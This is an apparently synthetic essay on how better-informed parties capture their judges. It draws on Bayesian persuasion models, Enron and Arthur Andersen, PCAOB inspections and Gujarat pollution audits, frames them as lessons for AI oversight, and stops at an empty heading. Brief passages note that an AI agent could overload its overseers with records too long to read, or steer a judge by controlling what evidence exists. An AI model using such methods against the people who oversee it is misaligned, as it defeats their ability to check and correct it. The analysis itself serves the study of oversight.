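# Capture of judges by better-informed parties: what auditing, regulation, courts and medicine suggest for AI oversight

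## What it means for a judge to be captured by those who know more

Many institutions ask one person to judge another who knows more about the matter. The judge then depends for much of the evidence on someone with a stake in the decision. Capture occurs when that dependence shifts the decision toward the interest of the better-informed party. The term comes from the study of government regulation, but the problem extends well beyond regulation.

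The *judge* is whoever gives the verdict, in a courtroom or elsewhere. The *verdict* may be a signature on a set of accounts, a licence, a conviction or a patient's consent. The *informed party* is the person, firm or AI system that knows more than the judge and is being judged or supplies the judge's evidence.

Company auditors examine the books of firms whose managers hire and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who reported on their pollution. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft but leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Drug regulators judge medicines mostly on trials that the maker planned and paid for. Courts hear technical testimony from experts picked by one side. Patients agree to operations largely on the word of the surgeon who proposes them. Human overseers of AI systems face a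 similar difficulty. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at superhuman speed and scale.

### What counts as capture

A judge is captured when the better-informed party's influence makes the verdict follow that party's interest instead of the facts. To test for this, we can imagine that the facts are the same but the informed party wants the opposite result. If the verdict would also reverse, the party's interest was driving it.

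A judge can be captured through bribery, but also without a bribe and without noticing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most professionals with a conflict of interest never notice the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction. In their account, these professionals feel that their decisions are justified and that outsiders exaggerate the problem. The argument is based on general research into motivated reasoning and on auditors' incentives, so it does not establish how much of any particular scandal was unconscious. But if they are even partly right, penalties for dishonesty will fail to address much of the problem, and a judge's sincere assurance of independence is weak evidence that the judge is independent.

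Capture differs from honest error in that captured verdicts err mostly in one direction. A tired inspector who misreads a gauge, by contrast, will pass some bad equipment and fail some good equipment, and nobody's interest explains the pattern. But a lean in one direction does not prove capture. An examiner may pass weak candidates out of kindness, and a drug regulator may approve doubtful medicines because it fears keeping useful ones from the sick. An outsider who sees only the verdicts often cannot tell why they lean, so the most useful evidence comes from situations in which someone changed the informed party's hold over the judge and left everything else the same.

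Capture is harder to separate from justified reliance on expertise. If an engineer tells a town council that a bridge is unsafe and the council closes it, the council has deferred to someone who knows more and made a better decision as a result. The people who understand a question best often have a vested interest in it, as Moore and colleagues concede to those who are optimistic about conflicts of interest. Reliance is justified as long as the advice would have changed if the facts had been different. A captured judge and one who justifiably relies on an expert will give the same verdict when the truth favors the expert's interest, so the difference shows only in cases where the two conflict.

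### How much a verdict should move belief

A verdict is useful to other people because it gives them a reason to change their minds. Its *informativeness* is how much it should change their minds, measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the judge approves a good thing divided by the chance that the judge approves a bad one. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the odds after approval that a thing is good equal the odds before approval multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 therefore means that approval carries no information.

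Suppose that 80% of products are good, so the odds that a given product is good are 4 to 1. A sound judge approves 90% of the good products and 10% of the bad ones. A good product is then 9 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, so approval raises the odds to 36 to 1, and an observer who learns of the approval should be 97.3% confident that the product is good. Now suppose that the producers capture the judge, who still approves 90% of the good products but also approves 80% of the bad ones. A good product is then only 1.125 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, so approval raises the odds to just 4.5 to 1, and the observer's confidence should rise only from 80% to 81.8%.

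| For 1,000 products, 800 of them good | Sound judge | Captured judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good products approved | 720 | 720 |
| Bad products approved | 20 | 160 |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 9 | 1.125 |
| Chance that an approved product is good | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Chance that a rejected product is good | 30.8% | 66.7% |

Capture changes only the *false approval rate*, the share of bad cases that the judge approves, which rises from 10% to 80%. Producers of good products notice no difference and have no reason to complain. Rejections also become much less informative, since two out of three products that the captured judge rejects are good.

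Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge has been captured. The captured judge is right on 76% of the products, but a judge who approved everything would be right on 80%. When most products are good, a judge can be right most of the time while adding almost nothing to what everyone already believed.

The damage is greater if the public does not know about the capture. Observers who still trust the judge will expect 2.7% of approved products to be bad, when the true figure is 18.2%. An observer who knew the true ratio would ignore the verdict and look for other evidence. The same calculation matters for a machine that must decide whether to act on a human verdict, as in the off-switch game, a formal model of an AI system that can let a person shut it down.

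### Steering a rational judge without a lie

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a judge can be captured without being gullible or deceived. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. The judge therefore convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely (the paper assumes that an exact tie goes to the prosecutor). Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run and which questions to ask the experts, but must by law report the outcome of the investigation fully and honestly.

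Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because the 30% chance of guilt is below the threshold for conviction. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions than in either case.

The best investigation for the prosecutor has two possible results, incriminating and exonerating. A guilty defendant should always get the incriminating result, since letting a guilty person off gains the prosecutor nothing. That leaves the innocent. Let *p* be the chance that an innocent defendant also gets the incriminating result. By Bayes's rule, the judge who sees that result believes in guilt with probability

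0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*p*).

The judge convicts only if the probability of guilt, given an incriminating result, is at least 0.5. This means 0.7*p* can be no more than 0.3, so *p*, the chance that an innocent defendant gets an incriminating result, can be no more than 3/7, or about 43%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and so sets *p* at 3/7. The incriminating result then turns up in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all cases, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

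Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and convicted, 30 are innocent and convicted, and 40 are innocent and go free. The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without any evidence. The prosecutor's inquiry was honestly reported and correctly interpreted, yet it made the court no more accurate overall. Only the prosecutor benefited, by winning 60 convictions instead of none.

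A rational judge cannot resist because Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the true rate of guilt, 30%. They do here, since the judge is certain of innocence 40% of the time and thinks guilt an even bet the other 60%. The prosecutor is free to choose how the beliefs spread around that average, and so leaves the judge certain only in acquittals, where certainty does the prosecutor no extra harm, and brings every other case just up to the threshold for conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this strategy works quite generally when the judge would not already do what the persuader wants and when small changes in belief would leave the judge's action unchanged. The second condition usually holds for yes-or-no verdicts.

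In this example, the conviction rate under the prosecutor's best investigation is the share of guilty defendants divided by the probability of guilt at which the judge convicts. If the judge insisted on 90% certainty, the rate would fall from 60% to 33.3%, and the number of innocent people convicted per 100 defendants would fall from 30 to about 3. A demanding standard of proof therefore protects against wrongful convictions even when the other side designs all the evidence, and a party that cannot meet the standard has a motive to get it lowered.

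Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a good deal. Their prosecutor commits to an investigation before knowing how it will come out, cannot hide or distort the result, and controls everything the judge learns. The judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment to honest reporting with real cases. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Tobacco companies commission outside studies of the effects of smoking and may find the results hard to suppress, but they can limit beforehand how precise the studies will be. The assumption that the prosecutor controls everything the judge learns is harder to defend, and Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that an unexpected witness would upset the prosecutor's plan.

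The prosecutor in this model has no secret knowledge of the defendant's guilt. The advantage comes wholly from controlling what anyone will find out, and better-informed parties usually have other advantages as well as this control. The prosecutor also doesn't need to know the court's starting beliefs exactly. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, that record is consistent with any rate of guilt from about 20% to 70%. The paper works out which investigations hold up best under that uncertainty.

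A persuader who can also lie or conceal is no more dangerous to a rational judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains at least as much under their assumptions as in any other form of communication, because a judge who suspects lies discounts what the persuader says. Rules that force honest reporting therefore do not change the persuader's best strategy, as long as the persuader still decides what to investigate.

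### When rival parties help the judge

The prosecutor's power depended on having no competitor. Courts, legislatures and newspapers have long relied on rivals to expose what each would like to hide. Economists have defended this practice in two well-known ways, which rest on different assumptions.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider parties who know the relevant facts and can prove or withhold them, but cannot forge evidence. If the judge is shrewd enough, he can learn the facts without competition between the parties. Suppose a seller can document a product's quality on a scale from one to ten. If the judge treats silence as a sign of the lowest quality and rates every silent seller a one, every seller with a better product will document its quality.

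To draw conclusions from a seller's silence, a judge must know which variables matter and which way the seller's interest runs. A judge who has never heard of a certain kind of defect cannot infer anything from silence about it, and someone who knows less than the party under judgment is usually in this position. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition does not generally solve this problem. But if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive and ignorant judge can reach the right decision, because each side has reason to prove what the other would like to hide.

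*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) begins at an earlier stage, when nobody has the evidence and somebody must be motivated to make the effort to find it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument. A decision maker wants to know the case for and against a change. Evidence is hard to write into a contract, so the decision maker can reward investigators only according to the final decision. If one investigator looks into both sides and finds strong evidence for each, the findings cancel and the status quo stands, just as it would if the investigator had done no work.

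Suppose a search on either side has a 60% chance of finding something, and a single investigator earns a fee whenever the decision moves away from the status quo, in either direction. Searching one side earns the fee 60% of the time. Searching both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The second search takes effort and lowers the chance of payment, so the investigator will not make it. Paying for the status quo would be no better, since the investigator could then collect the fee without searching.

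Hiring two advocates solves this problem. Each searches for evidence on one side and earns a fee only if that side wins. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the opponent does not, which happens 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. A fee of a little over four times the cost of a search therefore covers that cost on average, and the decision maker gets both sides searched without overpaying. On this account, the partisanship of the adversarial system, which looks like a defect, is what motivates the advocates to search.

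Milgrom and Roberts ask whether parties will disclose the information they have, while Dewatripont and Tirole ask whether anyone will look for it. Beniers and colleagues use a version of the advocates' model in which investigators can neither forge nor conceal evidence. If they can conceal it, an advocate who finds something that helps the other side will hide it, and competition loses some of its advantage over a single impartial investigator. Beniers and colleagues also show that when both advocates search over a longer period and one succeeds early, the other loses the motive to continue unless the decision maker pays extra. Having the advocates take turns reduces the extra payment but slows the decision or leaves more uninvestigated.

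Rivals must also be able to afford to gather evidence. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey model two adversaries who spend resources gathering public evidence to sway a decision maker. As evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. In their laboratory test, people behaved much as the theory predicts, making mistakes in about 15% of cases. So when one side is poorly funded, the judge sees less evidence from it and more from its richer opponent.

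Competition can even reduce what the judge learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the example of two drug companies, each able to reveal how well its own drug works or to reveal nothing. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each drug has a 20% chance of doing so. If both companies reveal, each sells to 34% of customers. If neither does, each sells to 25%. If only one reveals, it sells to 20% and the silent company sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, and the customers learn nothing. If the companies had colluded, both would have revealed.

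The result reverses if each company can also test its competitor's drug, since each would then gladly publish the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each party alone must be able to reveal as much information as all of them could together. Few real contests fully meet this condition. An environmental group cannot enter a factory to take its own samples, and a defendant rarely has a crime laboratory. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge come close to meeting it.

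### Four channels of capture

These models and the human cases point to four ways an informed party can gain influence over a verdict. The four often operate together.

**Control of the evidence.** The prosecutor's example is the clearest case, because the judge weighs the evidence correctly but the prosecutor decides what evidence there is. A drug maker that designs its own trial and a surgeon who describes the risks of an operation both have some of this power, which grows with the gap in knowledge. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, find that an interest group has more influence over a regulator when it benefits from inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by how unequal the information is. Their model suggests that reducing what a regulated firm can gain from a favourable ruling would give it less reason to try to influence the regulator,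 even if the regulator's evidence got no better.

**Control of the judge's pay and career.** A judge may have adequate evidence but also a reason not to act on it. Moore and colleagues point out that accounting firms have incentives to avoid giving a negative opinion of the managers who hire them and pay their fees. Pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on plants in the same way, and expert witnesses depend on the lawyers who retain them. The prospect of next year's contract or a later job in the industry can be enough, even if no payment is tied to a particular verdict. Giving the judge more evidence does not remove the incentive to ignore it.

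**Influence on the judge's standards.** A party may find it easier to change the test than to pass it. In the prosecutor's example, lowering the threshold for conviction from 90% to 50% multiplied wrongful convictions by nine, though the evidence was no less honest. Such influence usually comes long before any particular verdict, in committees and consultations that few outsiders follow. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied hard against the proposal, and Moore and colleagues report that the eventual compromise let the sales continue as long as companies disclosed the fees. An auditor could then follow every rule and still have the conflict of interest that the Commission had set out to remove.

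**Overload.** Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out the others by sending many useless messages. Their judge reads everything without effort, so the worst any party can do is stay silent. Real judges have limited time and training. An informed party can hand over every document the law requires and rely on the volume and technicality to keep the judge from finding the few that matter. In regulation this is called *information capture*. Disclosure rules, the usual answer to concealment, can make it worse because they give the informed party a lawful reason to send more. An AI agent that acts faster than people can read a record of its actions could overload its overseers without anyone intending it.

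## Company auditors chosen and paid by their clients

Company audits open two of these channels at once, because the client supplies most of the auditor's evidence and also pays the auditor's fee. US law requires every publicly traded company to pay an outside auditor to examine its accounts. The auditor checks whether the accounts follow accepted accounting rules and issues an opinion. A "clean" opinion means the accounts fairly present the company's finances under those rules. It does not mean the company is healthy, though Moore and colleagues note that the public tends to expect companies with clean opinions to be safe from sudden collapse.

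The investors and lenders who rely on an auditor's opinion have little say in choosing the auditor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* describes the American system of the 1990s, in which a company's managers hired and paid its auditor and could dismiss it at will. Since 2002, a committee of outside directors has formally chosen the auditor at listed US companies, but the company still pays, and the auditors still spend their days with its managers. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large audit firm can survive losing a client, but the partner in charge of that client may have built a career on it.

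Managers know more than the auditor because they made the deals, kept the books and wrote the accounts. Much of what they write rests on judgment. For example, an asset that rarely trades has no market price, so its value in the accounts depends on assumptions the managers choose. The managers usually propose an accounting treatment, and the auditor decides whether the rules allow it but seldom works out a separate figure.

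### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, was both auditor and consultant to the energy company Enron. By 1999, according to Moore and colleagues, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. In 2000, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering a ban on such services, Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC's chairman a letter written by David Duncan, the Andersen partner who led the Enron audit. The letter described Andersen's double role as "valuable to the investing public".

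Andersen had an internal team, the Professional Standards Group, to hold its auditors to the rules, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged an SEC inquiry into its dealings with partnerships. It soon cut its previously reported profits by $650 million and collapsed. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm shut down. The Supreme Court later unanimously overturned the conviction.

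Andersen had approved at least one misstatement larger than Enron's. Waste Management, another client, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and after Enron's collapse a third client, WorldCom, lowered its previously reported profits by $9 billion.

### Self-deception or deliberate cheating

Economists who model auditing have usually assumed that the auditor knows the truth and chooses between reporting it and colluding with the managers. According to moral seduction theory, introduced in the previous section, bias usually arises earlier, while the auditor is still forming a view.

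Moore and colleagues describe a bias that builds up over years. An auditor who hopes to keep a client gives more weight to evidence in the client's favour and looks harder for flaws in the rest. Auditing makes this easier because people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Suppose a client adopts an accounting method that the rules barely allow, and the auditor approves it. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules. Objecting would now cast doubt on the earlier approval, so the auditor says nothing. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting two past mistakes, and hopes the client will correct the problem. By the fourth year both are hiding what they did. At every stage, honesty would harm the auditor immediately, while the penalty for silence is uncertain and distant.

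Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and they did not reconstruct it from Andersen's files. In their account, the process ends in a deliberate cover-up, so evidence that an auditor lied in the final year does not show that the auditor intended to lie from the start.

The experiments behind the theory began outside accounting. MIT Sloan Management Review describes how George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the papers from a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played either the plaintiff or the defendant and privately predicted what an impartial judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants who had read the same papers. The gap remained when the researchers paid for accurate predictions. When they explained the bias to participants, the participants expected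 it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank substantially when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. Hired auditors cannot use this remedy because they know who their client is before they read the file.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 working auditors from one of the four largest firms. Each auditor judged five invented cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half of them read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. A real client might have more influence, because no real client was involved here and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had all recently come from Andersen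 and had signed a consent form with the word "bias" in its title. Because the cases had no right answer, the result shows that auditors lean toward whoever hires them, but not how often they approve false accounts.

In a further experiment, volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave a private estimate of its value and earned a bonus if they came close to the $14 million set by a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap of almost $8 million. The advisers themselves estimated that their roles had created a gap of only about $1 million. The private estimates did not differ significantly between advisers who received a flat fee, a share of the gains or the prospect of more work, so taking a side seemed to be enough to shift them. But there were fewer than 20 advisers on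 each kind of pay and only a few dollars at stake, so the experiment can hardly show that a fee of several million dollars would have no effect.

These results show that auditors could slant their judgments without intending to, but not how often this explains a real failure. Some of Andersen's failures look deliberate. US regulators found that the firm had conspired to hide Waste Management's true figures, and in the Enron case Andersen's leaders overrode objections from the firm's own experts.

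The two explanations call for different remedies. Auditors who knowingly approve false accounts for fees will respond to penalties. If false approval would earn an auditor $1 million and the chance of exposure is one in three, a fine of more than $3 million should deter it. An auditor who does not notice the slant never makes this calculation, and investigators will not find the proof of intent that the SEC's commissioners sought in their 2000 hearings. If the slant is unconscious, the remedy is to remove the auditor's reason to favour the client.

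Moore and colleagues propose to do this by hiring each audit firm for a fixed term, perhaps five years, during which the client cannot dismiss it. A different firm would then take over. Auditors could not sell their clients other services or take jobs with them, and would make their own assessments instead of approving the managers' figures. Moore and colleagues also describe Joshua Ronen's proposal that companies insure investors against false accounts and the insurer hire the auditor. The insurer would lose money whenever false accounts got through, which would give it a reason to hire a strict auditor. Nobody has tried this on company accounts, but researchers have tested changing who pays pollution auditors in Gujarat.

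Disclosing the conflict of interest is a weak remedy alone, on either account. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing their interest, and in which people who knew the advice was slanted still did not discount it enough.

### How much fraud goes undetected

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, but Andersen's collapse gave researchers a way to estimate them. About a fifth of large listed US companies had used Andersen, and all of them suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched their accounts for frauds like Enron's. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared these companies with others that had not faced the same suspicion. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and was exposed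 between then and the end of 2003, so the companies had committed it without knowing that this scrutiny was coming.

The method rests on two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed all of it. If both hold, the share of Andersen's clients with an exposed fraud is the true rate of fraud. Among the other companies, the share with an exposed fraud is the true rate multiplied by the normal chance of detection. Dividing the second share by the first leaves the chance of detection:

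chance of detection = share exposed among other companies / share exposed among Andersen's former clients.

The study's totals imply that 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate their published accounts for reasons other than clerical errors, compared with 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%). The other companies' rate divided by the former Andersen clients' rate is 0.34. The same ratio for frauds exposed by auditors is 0.29, but this rests on only 21 cases, 7 among former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues combine the two measures into a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about a third of frauds normally come to light. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. All of these are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any court had ruled on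 intent.

If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the 33% estimate for the normal chance of detection is too high. If it caught only 80% of them, the chance would be about 26%. An error in this direction would strengthen the paper's conclusion.

This result would be weaker if the other assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, were wrong. If they had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the normal chance of detection would be 50%. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Half of these measures count misconduct that somebody had already caught, so they would miss a difference if Andersen had been unusually bad at catching it. The other half avoid this problem by predicting manipulation from patterns in the accounts, and they showed no significant difference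 either. The gap in exposed fraud also largely disappeared in 2004 to 2006, as we would expect if it came from a burst of scrutiny rather than a lasting difference between the companies.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, regulators outside finance 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron.

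Access to information explains part of this pattern, since employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work. Auditors have access too, but they lack a reward for exposing fraud. The study found that an auditor who did so was more likely to lose the client than one who stayed silent. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to different duties. Payment seems to make up for some of this. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of frauds, against 14% in other industries.

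If a third of frauds come to light and auditors expose a tenth of those, auditors publicly expose about 3 in every 100 frauds. This understates their work because it omits the false figures that auditors persuade clients to correct before publication. Still, it suggests that a clean opinion is weak evidence against a fraud that managers are determined to hide. But auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Fear of collapsing as Andersen did may also have helped.

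### Limits on consulting and on long relationships

Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Moore and colleagues note that the ban did not cover tax services and let regulators grant exemptions case by case. Studies already disagreed about whether consulting fees had biased audits, with several on each side. The limits removed one motive for leniency, a large one at a firm like Andersen, but even a complete ban would leave auditors dependent on their clients for the audit fee. In the valuation experiment, advisers paid a flat fee slanted their estimates even though they had no consulting work to protect.

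The act also requires the partner who leads an audit to step down after five years. A new partner has no past approvals to defend, which should keep doubtful judgments from leading to a cover-up. But the same firm gave the earlier approvals, and it could lose the client and be sued if the new partner exposes a colleague's mistake.

Changing the whole firm goes further. The European Union has required listed companies to do this since 2016, normally after ten years, with extensions in some cases. A new firm reviews old decisions afresh and knows that another firm will one day review its own. But it does not know the business, and critics expect it to make more errors in its first years. Moore and colleagues reviewed studies of forced rotation in 2006 and found conflicting evidence on whether it helps or harms audits. They think the danger of unfamiliarity is exaggerated, and argue that auditors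 who must keep finding new clients will guard their reputations more carefully. But if managers choose the auditor, a reputation for being accommodating may win more clients than one for rigour.

Andersen's collapse forced hundreds of companies to change audit firms at once, and auditors then exposed fraud at its former clients more than three times as often as elsewhere. This suggests that new auditors catch much more fraud, but it probably overstates what routine rotation would achieve, because the new auditors had good reason to distrust Andersen's work, whereas a firm taking over on schedule from a respected rival does not. Some clients also kept the same partner, who had moved to the new firm. Dyck and colleagues cite one estimate that this happened at a quarter of Andersen's former clients. Unlike the collapse, scheduled rotation may also deter managers from cheating, because they can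 see it coming.

### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. It inspects the largest firms every year. Its inspectors review selected audits, most chosen by risk and some at random. The most serious findings, published in Part I.A of the inspection report, are cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct.

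The theory of moral seduction suggests that inspection should work better than lawsuits. Inspection usually comes within a year or two, and inspectors do not have to prove that anyone meant to do wrong. Moore and colleagues also argue that people reason more self-critically when they must answer to experts whose views they cannot guess in advance, as auditors must when they face a good inspector.

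It is hard to tell from the PCAOB's own figures whether inspection improves audits, because the PCAOB both carries out the inspections and measures the result. Some foreign governments refused to let it inspect audit firms in their countries that had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed less sign of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than a falling deficiency rate.

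### The dispute over the 2025 inspections

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. The rate of serious deficiencies had fallen from 20% to 8% at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for three years.

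| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The firms say that their audits have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own association, also credits the firms with real progress on problems found in earlier inspections (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). It cautions against reading too much into deficiency rates, since inspectors do not pick a representative sample and a deficiency rarely means that the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits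 inspected in 2025 led to a restatement. By the same reasoning, a fall in deficiencies is only weak evidence that accounts have become more accurate.

The other explanation is that the inspector became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) sets out the case. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce staff. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been about 17%. The post puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000, but that calculation cannot rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked.

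The post's author also found the reports' dates odd. All four had carried the same date a year earlier, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. EY's rate had also fallen furthest. Firms may challenge a draft report before the board, and later before the SEC, and those challenges are secret by law. The author suspects that one or more firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but concedes that this is speculation.

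Some evidence counts against the suspicion. The PCAOB's acting chair reported lower deficiency rates in September 2025, months before the new members took office, though he could not yet say how much lower (Ho 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). The Big Four's rate was also 12% in 2020 before it climbed to 26%, so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks in a trend that starts in 2022. The PCAOB was criticised in the post for not publishing a staff study of the improvement. It has since published one, which found progress across a broad range of firms (Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), but that study comes from the regulator whose rigour is in doubt.

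Comparisons with other audits do not settle whether the American firms improved or the PCAOB's inspections softened. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that the PCAOB faulted 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75%. The PCAOB was still finding faults, but a general softening would also have produced a decline. *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (Accounting Today, 2026) reports that regulators across 52 jurisdictions found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected at the six largest global networks, up from 34% the year before. That makes a large worldwide improvement in audit methods unlikely, but the American firms could have improved on their own.

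The draft reports would be the most direct evidence. If they contained many serious findings missing from the published versions, somebody removed those findings, and the firms' written challenges would show why. Client companies' audit committees can ask their auditors for these papers, and Congress could demand them. The drafts would not show whether inspectors had been more lenient from the start. To check, experienced inspectors could re-examine a random sample of audit files from 2024 and 2025, using one standard and without knowing which year's inspection had passed or failed each file. If they found the same improvement, the audits themselves had got better. The PCAOB could also publish how it chose the audits each year and how many hours its inspectors spent on them.

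There may be less to compare in future years, because the new board plans to inspect firms' quality control systems instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits. It has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Restatements would be a check from outside the inspection process, but they take years to appear, and only one inspected audit in 312 leads to one, so even a doubling of that rate would be hard to tell from chance.

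## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment that changed who pays

Pollution audits are better than company accounts for testing whether auditors report more honestly once their clients stop choosing and paying them, because a second person can return to the same chimney or drain and repeat the measurement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year test they ran in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board monitors about 20,000 plants.

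The audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution board.

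### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The court had foreseen some of the dangers. Each audit team needed four members with set qualifications, and the board had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

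Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory work. Many auditors therefore could not have taken all the readings they reported. An auditor and a plant that had agreed on the result beforehand had no reason to pay a laboratory.

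Everyone involved knew the system was failing. The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review, and the industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up. The three-year limit is much stricter than the ten years the European Union normally allows company auditors, but it did not keep the auditors honest, probably because the plant also chose the replacement.

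### The new rules

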